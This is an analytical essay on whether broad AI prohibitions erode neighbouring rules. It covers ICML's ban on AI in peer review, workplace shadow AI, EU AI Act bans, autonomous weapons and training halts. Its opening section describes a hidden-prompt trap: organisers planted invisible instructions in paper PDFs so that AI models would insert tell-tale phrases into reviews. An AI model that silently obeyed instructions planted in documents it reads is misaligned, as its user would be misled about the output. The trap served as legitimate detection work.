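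Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026), in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*, explain how the organisers caught reviewers who used AI after agreeing not to. The organisers hid text in each paper's PDF that an AI model would read but a person would not see. It contained instructions to include two phrases, chosen at random from a list of 170,000, in any review the model wrote. The organisers put the chance of even one false accusation at about one in 10,000, and a person checked every case. They found the phrases in 795 reviews by 506 reviewers who had agreed not to use AI. Many of these reviewers had to review because they had submitted papers of their own, and the conference rejected 497 of those papers.

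The trap worked only on reviewers who gave the PDF to an AI model and copied out the answer. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports a later anonymous survey that left out the people already caught. Of 732 respondents under the ban, 165 (22.5%) admitted using AI. If these respondents were typical of the roughly 11,000 reviewers under the ban, the trap caught about one offender in six. The true number of offenders may be higher, since software that detects AI-written text classified only about half of a sample of reviews under the ban as wholly human. But such software often misclassifies lightly polished text as AI-written, and the ban allowed ordinary grammar checkers.

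The ban still reduced AI use. ICML randomly assigned 1,920 reviewers who would accept either policy to one of the two. The detection software classified 48% of the reviews it checked from the group under the ban as wholly human, compared with 35% from the other group. Among surveyed reviewers who used no AI and explained why, 62% mentioned the policy.

This experiment is also a rare test of spillover, because both groups had the same neighbouring duty to read the whole paper and write a careful review. If a widely broken ban made people careless in general, the group under the ban should have written worse reviews. Senior researchers rated both groups' reviews of the same 560 papers. The average difference was 0.007 points on a scale from −2.5 to 2.5, with a margin of error of about 0.1, so any difference was small.

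A second comparison was less favourable to the ban. ICML moved 1,686 randomly chosen papers from the looser policy to the ban. Senior researchers rated the reviews of those papers 0.08 points lower, on the same scale, than reviews of papers left under the looser policy. The gap is very unlikely to be due to chance, but it halved when Kim and colleagues accounted for review length.

Neither result is conclusive. AI help may itself have changed the quality of the reviews, so a gap in quality wouldn't prove that reviewers had become less diligent, and diligence could have fallen slightly without producing one. Reviewers also worked alone and couldn't see how many others were cheating, so they couldn't follow others' example. Still, this is randomised evidence on a real AI ban and a real neighbouring duty, and it suggests that any harm to diligence was small.

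### Whether permission works better

Under the looser policy, 36.5% of 425 reviewers admitted at least one use that the policy forbade. For example, 24% had asked AI for feedback, questions or difficult cases to raise, and 15% had asked it to identify a paper's strengths or weaknesses.

The relevant norm is that reviewers should form their own judgment. Under the ban, only 22.5% admitted using AI for anything, so no more than that admitted using it to judge papers. These figures suggest that the strict rule protected independent judgment better than the realistic one, but the comparison is shaky. Reviewers partly chose their policy, so the looser one attracted more people who like using AI, and people under the ban had more reason to deny using it. If the software is right about half of the reviews written under the ban, the looser policy may have done no worse.

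Reviewers disagreed about what to do if nobody could enforce the rules. Some thought that any permitted use would grow until AI wrote whole reviews, so only a complete ban made sense. Others said that unenforceable limits "punish honest reviewers while doing nothing about bad actors". The survey can't show which group correctly predicted how people would respond to a weak rule.

ICLR, another machine-learning conference, takes a third approach. It lets authors and reviewers use AI if they disclose it, and rejects papers whose authors used it extensively without saying so. Under this policy, an honest person has no reason to hide their AI use.

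In *Better Ask for Forgiveness than Permission*, Hwang, Wong and colleagues (2026) showed 100 freelancers AI policies that clients had written, ranging from a complete ban to full automation, and asked what they would do. The freelancers were more willing to volunteer their AI use when the policy allowed it. Clients who banned AI still expected anyone who broke the ban to say so, but freelancers often concluded that they should keep quiet because disclosure would only confirm misconduct.

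Some of this gap is trivial, since a freelancer who plans to obey a ban expects to have nothing to disclose. Hwang and colleagues also measured intentions, not behaviour. The reasoning is still hard to fault. Under a ban, disclosing AI use means admitting to breaking the rule, so the ban weakens the neighbouring norm of openness even among people who respect their client as much as ever.

### Hidden AI use at work

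Many workers hide their AI use whether or not their employer has banned it. Deloitte surveyed 25,000 British workers in May and June 2026. Almost a third had used generative AI without their employer knowing, according to Telecompaper's *New Deloitte study highlights scale of shadow AI use by UK workers*. But Claims Journal's *UK Workers Hide AI Use From Their Bosses, Deloitte Survey Finds* (2026) reports that only about one in ten had used a tool their employer had banned or would disapprove of. So most of the hiding was probably not about bans. Another likely motive, according to the same article, is that 63% of the workers worried their manager might think AI could do their job.

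The figures that look worst for bans come from University of Melbourne and KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025), a survey of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries (Melbourne Business School, *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge*, 2025). It asked employees who use AI whether they had broken their employer's policies on it, for instance by putting customer information into a public tool. Among those whose employer banned generative AI, 67% reported doing such things, compared with 56% where a policy guided its use and 33% where there was no policy.

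This doesn't prove that bans double the risk to confidential data. People can hardly break a policy that doesn't exist, so some of the difference comes from the question itself. Some employers also banned AI because staff had already been careless. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) gives the example of Samsung, which banned generative AI tools in 2023 after employees had uploaded secret source code to a public chatbot.

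The third reason is that a ban changes who still uses AI. Suppose 60 employees at a company use AI, and 20 of them put confidential data into it. The company bans AI, and 30 of the 40 careful users stop, but the careless ones ignore the ban.

| | Employees using AI | Of those, put confidential data into it | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the ban | 60 | 20 | 33% |
| After the ban | 30 | 20 | 67% |

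The share doubles even though nobody has become more careless, so we can't use the survey to determine whether bans cause leaks. Only 6% of employees said their employer had a ban.

A ban could still cause leaks by removing the safe way to use AI. A worker with an approved account that keeps company data private has little reason to use a personal one. If the company blocks every AI tool, she may turn to a free one on her phone. James Longster, a technology lawyer quoted in the Claims Journal article, said such tools nearly always train on what people enter. Something similar may have happened when the United States stopped sales of a weaker chip and Chinese buyers turned to stronger, smuggled ones.

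In some cases, one breach has led directly to another. Gloucestershire Police dismissed a member of staff who used AI against the force's rules and got around blocked websites through personal accounts, so breaking the AI rule also meant evading the force's security controls. A company could find out how common this is by introducing a ban in some offices before others and counting the confidential files that leave each office's network. This count would miss what people type into their own phones, which also makes these bans hard for employers to enforce.

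A ban on AI that is a nuisance to most staff can be nearly impossible to follow for someone who depends on the tool to keep up. In *"Game Changer" or "Overenthusiastic Drunk Acquaintance"?* (2025), blind and partially sighted software professionals describe using AI secretly where their company forbade it. One participant could not search through windows for a chat message while colleagues waited in a meeting. Another, who sometimes managed other employees, had "turned a blind eye" when they used AI responsibly. That kept useful work going, but it also taught those employees that their manager did not take the rule seriously.

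The University of Melbourne and KPMG found that 59% of students had used AI in ways that broke their school's or university's policies, but only about one in five said theirs had banned generative AI. Most of these students must therefore have broken policies that allow some use, or policies they didn't understand.

### The practices that the EU forbids

The EU AI Act's first bans have applied since 2 February 2025. They cover AI that manipulates people or exploits their vulnerabilities in ways likely to cause serious harm, social scoring, and predicting from profiling alone that someone will commit a crime. They also forbid companies to build facial-recognition databases by scraping images indiscriminately, to read emotions in workplaces and schools, or to infer traits such as race or religion from biometric data. Police may use live facial recognition in public places only in certain serious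 cases. The nudifier ban was added to this list in December 2026.

These bans bind companies and public bodies that sell or use AI in the EU, and fines have been possible since August 2025. There has been little enforcement, partly because most member states were slow to name a regulator. Breaches are also hard to detect. An employee may never learn that software is rating her mood from her voice, and a regulator would probably need a complaint or a leak to find out.

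But most of the bans are close to existing practice, because few European companies did what they prohibit or wanted to. The exceptions arise where a banned use is close to a permitted one. Under the Commission's guidelines of February 2025, a call centre may not track its employees' emotions but may track its customers', subject to other rules. The same software can do both, so a firm that ignores the ban would have a reason to describe its system as a tool for tracking customers. The neighbouring rule most at risk is therefore again one that requires an honest description.

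The clearest case of disobedience is Clearview AI, an American company that collected billions of photographs of faces from the internet. European authorities have fined it under existing privacy law since 2022, and the Dutch data protection authority fined it €30.5 million in September 2024. Clearview said that European privacy law did not apply to it. It rejected that law years before the ban existed, so the ban can't have caused its disobedience.

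In March 2025 Hungary's parliament let police use facial recognition to identify people at banned gatherings, a measure aimed at Budapest's Pride march. Critics argued that this broke the AI Act. But the Hungarian government had been in open conflict with the EU over the rule of law for years. That conflict explains its attitude to the AI Act and to the neighbouring right of assembly better than any flaw in the Act's prohibition does.

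### Whether the AI Act's delays show contempt

In July 2026, the EU decided to postpone the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems. The lack of technical standards is a simpler explanation for the delay than firms no longer taking the law seriously.

In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and ASML, also lobbied the Commission for a two-year delay. The request suggests that these companies expected to have to comply, since a company that had no respect for the Act and expected no enforcement could have ignored the deadline.

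The regulation that postponed the high-risk duties also added a new ban. If disrespect for the bans had spread to the rest of the Act, lawmakers would probably have come under pressure to soften the bans as well.

However, the delay itself may do some harm. Firms that prepared early paid for work that their rivals could put off, and all of them learned that a deadline can move. In Tyler's terms, this is a fault in how officials made and administered the rules. The harm would be visible after December 2027 if firms were still unprepared and said they had expected another delay.

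### A treaty ban on autonomous weapons

*Law and Ethics for Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2013), by the legal scholars Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman, contains the best-known argument that a ban on autonomous weapons would fail. They expected armies to automate weapons gradually, one function at a time, so that no clear line would separate a lawful weapon from an unlawful one. They thought the states whose weapons were most worrying would ignore a ban, and feared it would hold back systems that might spare civilians by aiming better than soldiers do. They preferred to develop standards step by step from the existing law of war.

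Weapons have developed much as they predicted. Israel's Harpy drone, in service since the 1990s, can circle an area and dive at a radar it detects. In Ukraine, some drones lock on to a target and finish the attack by themselves after jamming cuts off the operator. From the ground, such a drone looks like one that a person is steering, and the difference may be a software update, so inspectors could not count autonomous weapons the way they count missiles.

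Supporters of a ban reply that many useful rules have had holdouts. They often cite the 1995 protocol against blinding laser weapons, which states agreed before any army had used such weapons on a large scale. The protocol is a fair precedent for acting early, but it is weak evidence that states will give up a weapon they badly want, because armies had other ways to disable an enemy. Drones that work despite jamming are much more valuable to armies than blinding lasers were.

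Two supporters of a ban, the physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann, also tried to answer the objection about verification. In 2013 they proposed that armies keep a sealed electronic record of each attack, including the operator's decision, so that investigators could later check whether a person had chosen the target. That might work for an army that wants to prove its compliance, but one that expects to break the ban would not keep honest records, or would not hand them over.

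Anderson and Waxman argue that states would break the ban. No such treaty is in force, so there is no direct evidence of whether this would weaken other rules. The history of other weapons is fairly reassuring. The major navies ignored the submarine rule of 1936 but mostly refrained from shooting survivors, and Morrow found little sign that states retaliate for violations of one rule of war by breaking another.

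Broad AI prohibitions do seem to put one neighbouring duty at risk, the legal review of new weapons. States that belong to Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions must check whether each new weapon is lawful before they use it. A state that secretly broke a ban on autonomous weapons would have to keep the weapon out of this review, or record that a person controls it when nobody does. The US Army's false training reports show how easily this kind of falsification can become a habit. But few states are known to conduct these reviews, and those that do keep most of them secret, so there may be little honest reporting for a ban to erode.

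The treaty that diplomats are discussing is narrower than the one Anderson and Waxman attacked. A group of government experts has been meeting in Geneva since 2017 and had to finish its work before a review conference in November 2026. Its working text would forbid weapons that can't be used in line with the law of war and require suitable human judgment and control over others. The group decides by consensus, so one country can block an agreement. In November 2025, a UN General Assembly committee voted 156 to 5 to press the talks forward. The United States and Russia voted against.

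A treaty like this would be easier to respect because it partly repeats existing law. Any army that used a forbidden weapon would already be breaking the older rule against indiscriminate attacks. But if "suitable human judgment" is as vague as some company safety frameworks, each state could decide for itself that it complies.

### Halting or slowing the training of AI models

No law has yet halted the training of advanced AI models, but people have called for a halt. In March 2023 an open letter from the Future of Life Institute asked laboratories to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. No major laboratory stopped. Four months later seven companies made their safety promises to the White House, so ignoring this request did not keep them from accepting others. However, the letter was not binding, so the companies had not broken a rule by ignoring it.

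The proposals of 2026 are more modest. In July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to build tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Such tools would have to exist before a strict rule could be enforced.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a slowdown in September and set out proposed legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). The legislation would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the companies, and let the government block risky training. After creating a much stronger model, a company would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause. According to Axios, David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning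 that it would serve the companies it regulates.

Sacks has a point that Anthropic might gain from rules that smaller rivals would struggle to follow. But a waiting period would first bind whichever company had just moved ahead. That is often Anthropic, so this part of the plan is at least partly against its interest.

### What inspectors could check

A halt on very large training runs would be easier to check than most AI rules. Such runs need tens of thousands of specialised chips and as much electricity as a town, so officials could look for big data centres and ask who uses them. They would find it harder to tell what the chips are doing, since the same machines can train a new model or answer customers' questions. Checking other countries would be harder still. Epoch AI's highest estimate of how many chips smugglers took to China is more than five times its lowest.

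Amodei's waiting period concerns what a company does with a model it already has, and most of the evidence would be in the company's own computer logs, which evaluators inside the company could read. "Much stronger" would also need a precise definition, or a company could split one large improvement into several small ones and never have to wait.

The temptation to cheat would depend on how much the new model helps. Suppose a model makes research 30% faster. A company that used it immediately would do 117 days' worth of work in 90 days, so it would lose 27 days' worth by waiting. If the model made research three times as fast, the company would lose 180 days' worth. The rule would therefore be easiest to follow when it mattered least, and a fine large enough in the first case might be far too small in the second.

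Employees could be the best source of information about breaches. If 200 people had to know that a company was breaking the rule, and each independently had a 1% chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report would be about 87%. If AI did most of the work and only 20 people had to know, the chance would fall to about 18%. The letter suggests that some employees would be willing to speak up. Unlike the law-breaking partners in Acemoglu and Jackson's model, they would have no offence of their own to hide unless they had helped with the work.

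### Reports that would become confessions

A general halt would strain several neighbouring rules. The EU already requires developers to notify the Commission when the computation used to train a general-purpose model passes a certain threshold, and California requires reports of certain serious incidents. If a halt forbade training above the EU threshold, a company that broke it could not honestly notify the Commission, or report that its secret model had attacked another company's network, without admitting the offence.

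This is the freelancers' problem with much higher stakes. It could happen without anyone losing respect for the law, and it would hide the information regulators need most. A rule that required companies to register large training runs, without forbidding them, would carry much less of this risk. So would a short waiting period, because a company could report its new model truthfully and then obey the rule.

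A government could soften the conflict by promising not to use incident reports to prosecute breaches of the halt. A similar amnesty greatly increases reporting in Acemoglu and Jackson's model. The promise would weaken the halt, however, because companies could confess without much to fear.

### A rule the public may want

A halt would be far from what AI companies do, which makes it unrealistic by one part of the definition. But public opinion matters too. In an AP-NORC poll published on 8 October 2026, 64% of US adults, including majorities of both parties, said AI was developing too fast, while 8% said it was developing too slowly.

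That changes what follows from Robinson and Darley's argument. A strict rule that companies resent could improve the law's moral credibility with everyone else, including the jurors, witnesses and officials on whom enforcement depends. By the same argument, failing to enforce a popular halt would do more damage than failing to enforce an unpopular one, because the public would see powerful companies escape a rule it supported. The non-smokers in the German bistro disliked open breaches even though the unenforced ban had cleared some of the smoke.

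The poll is weaker support for a halt than it seems. People can think AI is developing too fast and still oppose a ban on training, as Amodei does, and those who support a halt might change their minds if it delayed a medicine or cost them money. Prohibition also began with wide support, and many supporters turned against it when they saw what enforcement involved.

### Which ban is most likely to weaken other rules

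Frequent violations of a ban do not always threaten other rules. The ratings below are judgments, and some rest on little evidence, as the last column shows. A general halt to training and a short wait are rated separately.

| Ban | Risk that people break it | Risk to neighbouring rules | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI use at work, in schools and in peer review | High | Moderate for disclosure, low for diligence | Surveys and one randomised experiment |
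| The EU's forbidden practices | Low, except for nudifiers and a few others | Low | A few cases |
| Autonomous weapons | High in a major war | Low | Earlier wars |
| General halt to advanced training | High if any major country stays out | High for reporting | Reasoning only |
| Wait of 60 to 90 days | Moderate, rising as models improve | Low to moderate | Reasoning only |

The evidence that broad AI prohibitions weaken other rules is strongest for institutional bans, though it is modest even there. These bans probably make people less open about using AI, but it is unproven that they cause leaks of confidential data, and any loss of care among ICML's reviewers under the ban was small. The EU's bans are the least worrying because most firms don't want to break them. Slow enforcement is a greater threat to the rest of the EU's AI Act than the bans are.

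A general halt to training carries the greatest risk of weakening other AI rules, although it has never been tried. The same few companies would be subject to the halt and to most other rules on advanced AI, and those other rules work only if the companies report honestly. This is a reason to build ways to verify compliance before imposing a halt, as the employees' letter proposes, and to protect honest reporting. The risk alone does not show that a halt would do more harm than good, because a halt that most companies obeyed might prevent much more harm than the loss of honest reporting would cause.
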